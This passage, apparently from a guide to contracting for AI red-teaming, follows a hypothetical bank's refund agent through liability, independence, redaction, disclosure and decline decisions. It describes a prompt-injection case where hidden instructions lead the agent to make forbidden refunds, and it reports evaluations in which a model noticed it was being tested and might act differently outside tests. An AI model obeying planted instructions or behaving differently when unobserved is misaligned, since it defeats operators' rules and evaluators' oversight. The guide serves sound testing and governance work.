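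The bank and the tester might agree on terms like these:

> The tester will pay for the bank's direct losses and for third-party claims to the extent that the tester caused them through negligence or by breaking the rules of engagement. Direct losses include wrongly paid refunds and the reasonable cost of correcting records and contacting customers. The tester's total liability under this contract, including indemnities and legal costs, is limited to $1 million. Within that total, its liability for weaknesses it fails to find is limited to $240,000. The bank will pay for third-party claims against the tester to the extent that they arise from the bank lacking a permission it said it had, or from testing that followed the rules of engagement and was done with reasonable care. No limit applies to fraud or deliberate harm. The tester will keep at least $2 million of professional indemnity insurance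 until 28 May 2030, and will tell the bank within five working days if the insurer cancels or reduces it.

The $1 million cap leaves room in the policy for legal costs and another client's claim. The $240,000 limit is twice the fee, so the tester could lose more than its fee if it does the work badly. The bank may also want to cap its own indemnity. The tester can agree to a cap for accidents but has good reason to resist one for missing permissions, because the bank said it had them.

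The bank could also have reduced the loss by limiting the live agent to $5,000 of refunds a day during the test. The agent would then have stopped after 25 payments.

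## Independence, confidentiality and the right to publish

A contract can limit what the tester owes the bank, but it doesn't bind a customer who opens an account because an advertisement called the agent "independently tested". That customer doesn't know who chose the tests, who paid for them or what the bank removed from the report. If outsiders will rely on a result, the tester needs different terms from the start.

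### Private tests and assessments for outsiders

The bank's test is private. The chief operating officer will use it to make a decision, and knows the test's limits because the bank agreed to them. If the bank left refunds out of the scope, a regulator reading the report might not notice the omission.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm developers' safety claims and add independence to the methods. An assessment can do little of either if the developer picks the tests and edits the results.

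Accountants make a similar distinction. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results. In an assurance engagement, the accountant also gives a conclusion meant to increase other readers' confidence. The bank's 12 attacks, each with a fixed number of attempts, are closer to the list of checks. They can support a finding such as "12 of 600 attempts produced a forbidden refund", but not a conclusion that the agent is safe for customers.

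| Term | Private test | Test that outsiders will rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The client may narrow it | The tester may add tests, and the report lists any that the client refused |
| Fee | Doesn't depend on the result | The same, and the report discloses who paid |
| Text of the report | Confidential to the client | The tester controls the public version, and the client may request redactions on listed grounds |
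| Fixes | The tester may help design them | Another firm designs them, or the report discloses the tester's role |
| Readers | Named people at the client | Named groups, with a statement of what each may rely on |

The last row affects liability. In New York, someone outside the contract can usually sue an accountant over a careless report only if the accountant knew that this particular party would rely on it for a particular purpose, and showed that knowledge in dealing with them. English courts also look closely at who the report was for and why. A tester who presents its findings to the bank's largest corporate customer may therefore take on a duty to that customer that the liability cap does not limit.

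A client may want to change who will read the report halfway through the engagement. If a bank decides in week three to show the report to customers, the tester should treat this as a new job with a new statement of work, because the bank chose the original scope for its own use.

### The AEF-1 standard and how SecureBio applies it

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. It has five parts: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom to analyse the evidence, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has publicly explained how it meets each part.

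On access, SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it received and tells readers if they weren't enough for a sound finding.

SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without funding, and its public reports disclose which applies. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives developers no control over its research. A commercial tester can meet all of these conditions, and the bank's acceptance criteria already keep the fee separate from the result. But the tester also earns a profit and hopes for repeat business, so readers outside the bank would also want to know if the bank provides, for example, 40% of the tester's revenue.

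SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information to be removed. They may not redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological information, which it identifies using a set list or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. It tells readers whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

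Two of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It publishes its own report or statement next to the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also keeps some test questions to itself and reports scores only as overall statistics, so that developers can't train a model to pass specific questions.

The bank's tester can't copy that last practice in full, because the bank's engineers need the exact transcripts to fix a flaw. The tester can hand over every attack that worked and keep back a few untried wordings of each for the retest. A fix that stops only the wordings the engineers have seen will fail that retest.

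AEF-1 is voluntary, and a published policy doesn't show how an evaluator behaves when a large client objects. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce promises that its final report will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. This offers a partial check, because readers can then compare the actual terms with the standard.

### Terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies

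An evaluator with employee-like access can report more but could also leak more, so the parties need clearer rules on publishing. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed terms for these embedded assessments. The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with its evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer would see the report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions were material.

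The proposal would also require a developer to explain any refusal of a request for information. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish its plan for responding to the recommendations.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

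A company with no veto over publication can still remove much of a report's evidence if it has a right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, readers couldn't check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

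#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors already included time to fix findings before publication.

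OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

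Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual term under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI when an employee speaks carelessly, but it also lets the company withhold accurate information. Apollo's remedy is to tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest.

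| Arrangement | What the developer may redact | Other limits on publishing | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | None on the main conclusions about risk | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | No results about internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
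| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | No information from staff conversations without attestation or independent proof | Any refusal to attest, and how the limits affected the conclusions |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | The developer reads the report first | Whether redactions are material |

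The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in the table, because it could keep an important finding from the public entirely. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. A commercial tester can ask for something similar, such as the right to give its unredacted report to the client's audit committee.

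#### Who pays

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot either, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

Anthropic pays Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

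Refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, since it may still need the company's cooperation later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's wish for good relationships with companies led it to let participants leave the exercise silently and to challenge relatively few of their redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. A testing firm that needs the client's fee as well as its goodwill should expect at least as much pressure.

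### Independent audits under Illinois SB 315

Illinois requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with its AI safety rules. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits start in 2028. The bank doesn't build such models, so this law doesn't require it to hire an auditor.

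An auditor of this kind checks whether a developer met its legal duties, while a red team tests whether an attack works. The two overlap because, as Charnock and colleagues note, the law also requires developers to publish a framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and their safeguards. Suppose a firm red-teams a developer's model, and the developer cites that test as evidence that it followed its framework. If the same firm later audited the developer, it would be judging its own work, which accountants call a self-review threat.

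A firm can follow AEF-1 and still fail to qualify as an auditor under a statute. A firm that hopes to win audit work should therefore decide which role it wants with each developer before it signs a red-team contract. It should also have a lawyer check its past work, fees and investments against the Act's independence requirement.

### When a redaction is too broad

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions in the October assessment were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Evaluators on site may also come across secrets unrelated to their task.

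Charnock and colleagues also mention the worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage the developer's reputation or lead to lawsuits. This is a reason to agree on procedures in advance, but not a good reason to redact, because it would apply to almost any bad finding.

Clients may accept a narrower right to redact if the tester can show that it keeps secrets well. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A firm that tests two competing banks could keep its teams apart in the same way.

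In 2025, when METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it checked whether the company's publicly stated reasons justified each redaction and whether the public version marked the redactions accurately. A commercial tester can use those checks and add a few more:

1. Does the passage belong to a category that the contract listed before anyone knew the results?
2. Can the client give a reason that the public version could repeat?
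3. Would a smaller cut protect the same secret, such as a rounded number or a delay until the fix is ready?
4. Would the client have removed the same detail from a favourable result?
5. Can a reader who sees only the remaining text still judge the conclusion? If not, the report must warn them.

Suppose the bank wants to remove "12 of 600" from a public summary because the figure might encourage attackers, but keep eight lines that read "0 of 300". The request fails the fourth check. The part useful to a thief is the attack's wording, and the tester can remove that without hiding how often the attack worked.

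### Legal privilege, subpoenas and whistleblowing

A client's lawyers may offer to hire the tester themselves, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report out of a future lawsuit. Privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice and, under separate rules, documents prepared for litigation. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a court can still make the client's engineers testify about a flaw they know of.

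Legal privilege often fails to protect security reports. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, written by the security firm Mandiant, to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One's outside lawyers had directed the work, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar services, and it shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court found that Mandiant would have written much the same report without any lawsuit. English law protects a document prepared for litigation only if litigation was reasonably in prospect and was the document's dominant purpose. A report on a routine pre-launch test is unlikely to qualify in either country.

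This kind of secrecy also conflicts with letting outsiders rely on the report. If the bank shows a privileged report to customers, it usually loses the privilege. US federal law lets the bank give privileged material to banking supervisors without losing the privilege against everyone else. A bank that quotes the favorable parts of a privileged report in court may have to produce the rest. The simplest arrangement is for the tester to write an ordinary factual report and for the lawyers to advise on it in a separate document.

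Courts and regulators can demand the report even if the non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing it. The contract should let the tester comply, but require it to tell the bank first if the law permits and to disclose only what the demand covers. The tester must suspend its normal deletion schedule once it receives a demand, because destroying the logs then could be a crime.

Whistleblowing laws also override confidentiality clauses. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Another federal law protects people, including individual contractors, who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. In the UK, a contract term is void if it prevents a worker from making a legally protected disclosure.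 EU whistleblowing rules also protect people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

These laws mostly protect individuals who report wrongdoing, and they protect reports to authorities more readily than leaks to the press. A serious flaw that the bank is working to fix may not count as wrongdoing. If the bank told its regulator that the tester had found nothing, an employee of the tester would have a much stronger case for reporting it.

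### Telling the model provider about a shared flaw

A hidden instruction that makes Claude ignore the bank's rules may also work on other companies' agents, and fixing the bank's own settings won't protect those companies. US and English law generally don't require a tester to warn the provider about such flaws, so any duty to do so has to come from a contractual promise. The bank's request to Anthropic already contains one.

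The tester should first check that the fault lies in the model. It can repeat the attack from the approved test account, replacing the bank's instructions with plain ones that name no company. If the attack still works, the tester can report it to Anthropic without revealing anything about the bank's customers or systems. The bank should see the report first, but two working days are enough for it to check for confidential details, and a longer review would leave other companies exposed.

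OpenAI aims to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, and asks the reporter not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. Its policy for flaws it finds in other companies' products gives OpenAI more freedom. It may inform national computer emergency teams or CISA without the vendor's consent, and it doesn't commit to strict publication timelines. A tester could reasonably ask its client for the same option, for use if the provider hasn't responded after an agreed period.

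### A clause for the bank on publicity

A company can mislead readers without redacting anything. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty.

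The bank could mislead readers even more with an accurate figure. Suppose it has fixed the leak of account data, and the final results cover 4,800 attempts. One refund attack worked in 12 of 600 attempts, and every other attack failed. The bank's marketing team proposes the line "Independent experts found that our agent resists 99.75% of attacks". The percentage is correct, since 12 is 0.25% of 4,800, but a thief would use the attack that works. That attack succeeded 2% of the time, so if attempts are independent, 100 of them would give the thief about an 87% chance of at least one refund.

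The tester and the bank could prevent this with a clause agreed before the test:

> The bank may give the full report to its regulators, auditors and lawyers. It may tell others about the results only by publishing the agreed summary in full or using a statement the tester has approved in writing. The summary will give the version tested, the test dates, who paid for the test, the number of attempts and successes for each attack, and what the tester did not test. The bank may require the tester to remove customer data and any details that would help someone carry out an attack that still works, but it may not remove a finding or success rate because it is unfavourable. The summary will mark each removal and state whether it affects the conclusions. The tester will answer requests for approval within three working days and may refuse only if a statement is inaccurate or misleading. If the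 bank publishes an inaccurate or misleading statement, it will correct it within five working days of the tester's notice. If it does not, the tester may publish a correction that contains only the facts needed and no customer data or attack details. Nothing in this contract prevents anyone from obeying a lawful demand or reporting suspected wrongdoing to an authority. Nor does it prevent the tester from reporting a flaw in Claude to Anthropic after giving the bank two working days to identify confidential details.

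Under this clause the tester would reject the marketing line but could approve this replacement, which doesn't tell a thief how to carry out the attack: "In May 2027 a firm we hired tried 12 kinds of attack on our agent. One kind obtained a forbidden refund in 12 of 600 attempts, so our staff now approve every refund."

The marketing team may prefer to publish nothing, which the clause allows because a private client has no duty to advertise its test. The bank's lawyers are more likely to object to the tester's right to publish a correction. They may fear that the tester will use it as a threat in a dispute over fees. To address this, the parties can let an independent lawyer decide within five working days whether the bank's statement is misleading. If the bank still objects, the tester can offer a simpler rule under which the bank never mentions the test or the tester's name in public.

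## Deciding whether to decline before signing

Before signing, the tester should separate gating conditions, which block the work until someone meets them, from ordinary terms, which the parties can trade for a different price, a narrower scope or added safeguards. The bank and the tester can negotiate publicity, for example, because either side can give way and still have a sound test. The refund supplier's consent is a gating condition because only the supplier can give it.

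### The gating conditions

| Gate | Evidence the tester needs | What isn't enough | Who decides at the testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | A signed letter, proof of the signatory's powers, and written consent from every outside owner | A promise to get consent later, or an indemnity if it's missing | The firm's lawyer |
| Lawful content | A sorted list of attacks, with legal advice on any that might produce restricted material | Secure storage for material that is illegal to make | The firm's lawyer |
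| A working stop contact | A named person who answers an unannounced call during testing hours and can halt the system | A shared mailbox, or a number nobody has tried | The test leader |
| No payment for a favourable result | The complete fee terms, including bonuses and promises of later work | A verbal assurance that the result won't matter | A director who earns no commission on the sale |

Each person in the last column can block the contract alone. The chief executive can send them new evidence but shouldn't overrule them. A one-person firm can pay an outside lawyer to review authority and content, and ask another tester to read the fee terms.

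Several companies publish a version of the authority gate. Pentest Limited's *Terms & Conditions* define a client as someone who has signed both a test authorisation form and a proposal acceptance form. Provecore's *Authorized Testing Policy* rules out verbal and email approval and requires rules of engagement signed by someone with authority.

Ezel's *Penetration Testing Authorization*, a template from a document vendor, is more useful because it requires evidence for each item, such as the client's control of a target or an outside owner's permission. The tester fills in the source, who verified it and when. The testers in Iowa had a signed letter, but on this template they would have had to leave the line for the county's permission blank.

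A reachable stop contact is a gate because a mistake can do more damage every hour that nobody halts the system. The bank's letter allows attacks at any hour, so the test leader should phone the contact at 3 a.m. on a night before testing starts. If nobody answers, the bank can find someone else to cover nights, or the tester can limit attacks to between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Changes like these can satisfy a gate, but a higher fee for the same job can't.

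Payment for a favourable result can be hard to recognise. A client might offer a bonus "for a smooth launch", hold back the last instalment until the board approves the agent, or mention a much larger contract next year if all goes well. The tester can ask for the contract to state that no payment or future work depends on the findings. Paying for each flaw creates the opposite bias, towards exaggeration. In a private test, the parties can control that bias by agreeing beforehand how to rate severity, so per-flaw payment is a term to negotiate.

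### Terms the parties can trade

Most other problems can be solved with money or a workaround. If the bank can't provide a staging copy, it can limit live refunds and pay someone to watch the agent during attacks. If the bank can allow only 200 attempts per attack, the tester can accept that limit and report a weaker conclusion. A client in a hurry can choose fewer attacks.

Liability is usually negotiable too, although some testers treat it as fixed. Netragard's *What You Need to Know About Pentest Liability* argues that a good testing firm can't accept liability for actions performed in good faith. Taken literally, that would rule out the bank's proposed contract, because testers can make careless mistakes in good faith. But other established firms accept liability up to a cap, so Netragard's position isn't an industry rule. A tester should still decline if a plausible claim could bankrupt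 it and the client won't reduce either the cap or the risk.

### What a higher price can and can't cover

Suppose the job costs the tester $90,000 to carry out, which leaves a margin of $30,000 from the bank's $120,000 fee. Suppose also that one kind of accident could cost the firm $2 million that no insurer will pay. If the chance of that accident is *p*, the expected profit is:

$30,000 − (*p* × $2,000,000)

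The job breaks even when *p* is 30,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1.5%. On average, the tester would make $10,000 if *p* were 1% and lose $10,000 if it were 2%.

The tester can use the same calculation to compare remedies. At a 2% risk, raising the fee by $10,000 only brings the job back to break-even. If the tester instead spends $10,000 on a dummy refund system that cuts the risk to 0.5%, the expected profit is $10,000. The dummy system also protects the bank's customers, which a higher fee doesn't.

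This calculation is weak because the tester can only guess the probability of a loss. A firm would need about 200 similar jobs without such a loss to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1.5%. A small firm could also go bankrupt taking jobs that break even on average. Fifty jobs at a 1.5% risk would earn $1.5 million in margins, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one $2 million loss is about 53%.

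Even a perfect estimate can't make up for a failed gate. If the refund supplier hasn't consented, the bank can raise the break-even risk to 6.5% by adding $100,000 to the fee, but that doesn't replace the supplier's consent. The break-even calculation counts only the tester's money, not losses to the supplier and the customers or the harm to the employee who might be prosecuted. It also treats harm as a matter of chance, but unauthorised access can be an offence even if nothing breaks.

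More money doesn't make up for failing the other gates either. A larger bonus for a favourable result gives the tester a stronger reason to be lenient. If nobody can stop the agent, the tester has no good reason to assume the loss would end at $2 million.

### The acceptance rules of ISAE 3000

Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether to accept assurance work. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers subjects other than past financial results. People who aren't accountants can use it if they meet equally demanding ethical and quality requirements. The UK version, the FRC's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), is compulsory for certain public-interest engagements and voluntary for most others.

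A practitioner may accept an engagement only with no reason to expect a breach of ethical rules, including those on independence. The team must have the right skills between them. The practitioner and the client must also agree on the terms, including what the practitioner will report, and certain preconditions must hold. If the bank wanted a conclusion about refunds that its corporate customers could rely on, the preconditions might apply like this:

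| Precondition | What it would mean for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Suitable roles | The bank acknowledges that it is responsible for the agent |
| A subject that people can measure consistently | "How version 4.2 handles refund requests", rather than "the agent's safety" |
| Suitable criteria that readers can see | A published list of forbidden refunds and the success rate that counts as a failure |
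| Enough evidence | The tester expects to get the planned attempts and complete logs |
| A written conclusion | The report answers the question that the customers are asking |
| A rational purpose | The bank hasn't left out the worst part of the agent or planned to misuse the tester's name |

Criteria are suitable if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results. The IAASB rejects vague descriptions of expectations, so "behaves responsibly" wouldn't be a suitable criterion.

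If a precondition is missing, the practitioner must discuss it with the client. If the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report can't claim to follow the standard. The practitioner must also refuse if the client's limits on the scope would prevent any conclusion, unless the law requires the work.

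A client may respond by asking for limited assurance, which is weaker than reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, while limited assurance leads to a statement about whether the practitioner noticed anything that suggests a serious error. The IAASB doesn't accept a lack of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance, so the bank couldn't withhold its refund logs and ask for limited assurance instead.

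#### Where the comparison with red teaming holds

The rule on evidence applies well here too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment (seriously harmful behaviour that the developer didn't intend), but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time, and gave no formal assessment.

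AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and chose instead to report its findings. It found no sabotage of safety research in its tasks, but warned that the model might behave differently outside a test. When asked, the model recognised 45.5% of AISI's single test conversations as tests. Both choices are defensible, because AISI described what happened in a limited set of tasks, while a formal verdict from Apollo would have gone beyond Apollo's evidence.

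Apollo stopped after work had begun, but a commercial tester can raise the same problem before signing by asking what would make the results useless and how long the extra experiments would take. If a client wants a verdict in three days on a question that needs three weeks, the tester should offer to answer a narrower question or decline.

The rule on competence also applies to AI red-teaming. A firm that has tested only chatbots shouldn't agree to test a payment agent unless it can add someone who understands payment systems.

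#### Where the comparison fails

An assurance engagement has at least three parties: the organisation responsible for the subject, the practitioner, and readers who will rely on the conclusion. The bank's private test has no outside readers. The IAASB standard also excludes consulting and agreed-upon procedures. The bank can therefore narrow a private test in ways that would force an accountant to refuse assurance work, provided the report states what the tester left out.

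A red-team tester, unlike someone reading a ledger, may commit an offence just by doing the work. The acceptance rules in ISAE 3000 don't require the tester to check whether a supplier has agreed to an attack on its computers, so a tester who followed only those rules could accept an engagement without confirming that consent.

AI assurance also lacks agreed criteria. Brown (2026) argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 already provides the right structure and that the field should concentrate on what to measure. In audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, accounting firms could check whether a company had followed its procedures but struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved, and each firm had to develop its own criteria. Brown also notes that nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample, and that few people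 have both assurance and technical skills. Brown's company, BABL AI, trains AI auditors and so benefits from wider use of such standards, but the gaps Brown describes are still reasons to doubt easy claims of assurance.

A client and a tester may understand the word "assurance" in a proposal differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) uses it for a constructive process that examines both how an organisation builds a system and how the system performs, and recommends improvements throughout the system's life. A client who understands the word this way may expect the tester to help design fixes, which an accountant would consider a self-review threat. The tester should ask which kind of assurance the client wants before discussing the fee.

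A red team may also join an accountant's engagement as an outside expert. The accountant must then assess the red team's competence and ask about interests and relationships that might affect its objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so a red team offered such work in 2027 should check the new version.

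### Published policies on declining work

SecureBio may change or decline an evaluation if it finds the safeguards against misuse of its tests "inadequate". Its biological test questions could be dangerous if misused. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its private tests, forbids them from training models on any of its questions, and adds unique markers that help it detect leaks. SecureBio says its procedures guard against harmful misuse even if a company breaks the contract.

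The right to modify a test is useful because it gives SecureBio an alternative to refusing. But SecureBio doesn't define "inadequate", so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. The bank's tester could adopt a more specific rule for attack prompts that work. If the bank planned to store these prompts where every employee could read them, the tester would ask for a restricted folder and decline if the bank refused.

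Few security firms and other evaluators seem to have published comparable policies, though some may keep theirs private. NCC Group's *Code of Ethics* (2025) commits the company to turning away customers who would compromise its values. It mentions an internal process for assessing doubtful customers but doesn't give the criteria. Publishing the criteria makes it easier to refuse a client, because a salesperson can point to a rule that existed before the client called.

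### Arguments against refusing

Declining can leave the bank's customers exposed to risks that a careful tester could have reduced, because the bank may launch its agent untested or hire a firm that never asks who owns the refund system. Testers therefore have a good reason not to walk away over a negotiable term, such as a liability cap slightly higher than they wanted.

The risk that a careless firm will take the work instead is a poor reason to ignore a failed gate. A tester who attacks the supplier without consent for that reason does what they feared the careless firm would do. If the tester earns a bonus for favorable results, the test may also leave customers worse off than no test, because the bank could launch with more confidence than the evidence supports.

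The tester usually has other options before refusing the whole job:

- **A partial scope.** The tester attacks only the parts that the client can lawfully offer. ISAE 3000 allows something similar when suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, and the report may need to explain that it doesn't cover the rest. This fails if the attacks can still reach the excluded part, or if the client plans to present the partial result as a test of everything.
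- **Conditional acceptance.** The parties sign, but the work can't start until named conditions are met, and the contract lapses if they aren't met by a set date. This fails if the client treats the signature as permission, or if the tester books staff and then feels pressure to waive a condition. The client can pay a fixed fee to reserve the staff, which the tester keeps whether or not the work starts.
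- **Referral.** The tester suggests a firm with the missing skill, insurance or legal authorisation. This fails if the obstacle is the client's own lack of authority, since the other firm would face the same obstacle. The tester should get the client's permission before mentioning the project to anyone, and shouldn't take a commission for the referral.

If none of these works, the tester can still tell the client what would make the engagement acceptable. For example, a bank that learns it needs its supplier's consent can seek that consent before approaching another firm.

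### Three versions of the bank's offer

| | Supplier has consented | Supplier hasn't answered | Supplier has refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Every owner has signed | Every owner except the refund supplier has signed | The bank wants live refunds tested anyway and offers an indemnity |
| Content | Lawful, with invented records | Lawful, with invented records | Lawful, with invented records |
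| Stop contact | Answers at 3 a.m. | Answers only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Answers at 3 a.m. |
| Fee | $120,000 whatever the result | $120,000 whatever the result | $200,000, of which $50,000 depends on a report that supports the launch |
| Decision | Accept | Accept with conditions | Decline |

If the supplier consents, the tester should accept the engagement even with some imperfect terms. The bank might want slower payment or longer insurance coverage, for example, but the tester can account for those in the fee.

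If the supplier hasn't answered, the tester can accept on condition that the bank provides a dummy refund system by 26 April. The tester then confirms that the agent can't reach the real one, and attacks only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The parties also cancel the check on the live agent planned for 26 and 27 May unless the bank disconnects the refund tool.

The report's title must state that the tester didn't test the supplier's system. The chief operating officer can still learn how often the agent requests a forbidden refund, but not whether the supplier's own limits would block it. The bank should therefore keep requiring staff approval for every refund until someone has tested those limits. If the supplier consents partway through the test, the parties can add its system to the scope through a signed amendment.

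The last offer fails on both authority and payment, and the indemnity fixes neither problem. If the tester earned the bonus, the margin would be $110,000 after the same $90,000 in costs, and the break-even risk would rise to 5.5%. The tester first proposes the version with a dummy refund system and no bonus. The bank replies that live refunds are the purpose of the test, so the tester declines.

### The refusal letter

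The bank may forward a refusal letter to its board, its regulator or another testing firm. The letter therefore shouldn't accuse anyone, name the supplier or describe the system, whose existence may itself be confidential. The tester shouldn't invent an excuse such as a full calendar either, because the bank could offer a later date. The director who decided on the fee terms might write:

> Thank you for considering us for the work in your request of 12 April 2027. We cannot accept it on the current terms because they do not meet all the written conditions we apply to every engagement before we start. We have not tested the system, and our decision is not a judgement about its security or about anyone involved. We would be glad to consider a revised proposal, and I can explain by phone what it would need to include. We will keep your information confidential and return or delete it as our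 non-disclosure agreement requires.

The sentence saying the firm has not tested the system makes it harder for anyone to suggest later that the firm reviewed the agent and found nothing. The director can discuss the supplier's consent and the bonus by phone with someone at the bank who already knows about both.

The tester should also keep a short internal record of the date, the gates that failed, the evidence and the people who decided, as far as the non-disclosure agreement allows. The record should contain only facts, since a court might order the firm to produce it. If the bank returns in September with a new sponsor and the same $50,000 bonus, a colleague who never heard about the April offer will know what to check.

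## Pausing, suspending and withdrawing once work has begun

A gating condition that the client met before testing began can fail during the test. The refund supplier may withdraw its consent, the night contact may stop answering, or the agent may start paying real customers. By then the tester has attacks running on a timer, so the parties need to agree beforehand who can stop the test and what happens to the fee.

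### When to pause, suspend or withdraw

A pause halts the attacks that may be causing a problem while someone investigates. It usually lasts minutes or hours. A suspension halts all work that depends on something missing and lasts until the client restores it, which may take days. A withdrawal ends the engagement.

| Response | Triggers | Who decides | What lets work restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | An unexpected effect on a live system; exposure of a real person's data | Any tester, or the client's contact | The test leader and the contact agree on the cause and the fix |
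| Suspend | A lapsed permission; missing access; an unreachable stop contact | The test leader | Written proof that the client has restored what was missing |
| Withdraw | Deception; pressure to alter findings; unlawful instructions; a defect the client won't cure | A director, with a lawyer's advice | Only a new contract |

Even the most junior tester should be able to pause the test, because a false alarm is cheap. The bank's test costs $6,000 a day, or about $750 an hour, while a misbehaving agent could pay out $200,000 overnight. If nobody has found the cause by the end of the next working day, the pause should become a suspension.

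Withdrawal takes more judgement. Product managers and testers often disagree about how serious a finding is, but a manager who asks the tester to change "12 of 600" to "2 of 600" is asking for a false report. The tester should refuse and go to the chief operating officer, since the manager may not speak for the bank. If the chief operating officer makes the same request, the tester should withdraw. Similarly, a consent form signed by the wrong person at the supplier is a reason to suspend work, but a forged one is a reason to withdraw.

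A false report would remove the bank's main reason to fix the flaw. This weakens the argument for staying, which is that a tester who leaves can't press the bank to fix anything.

### Shutting down the test

The tester can follow the same steps for all three responses, although a short pause may not need all of them.

1. Stop the automated attacks, including scheduled runs and scripts that retry after an error.
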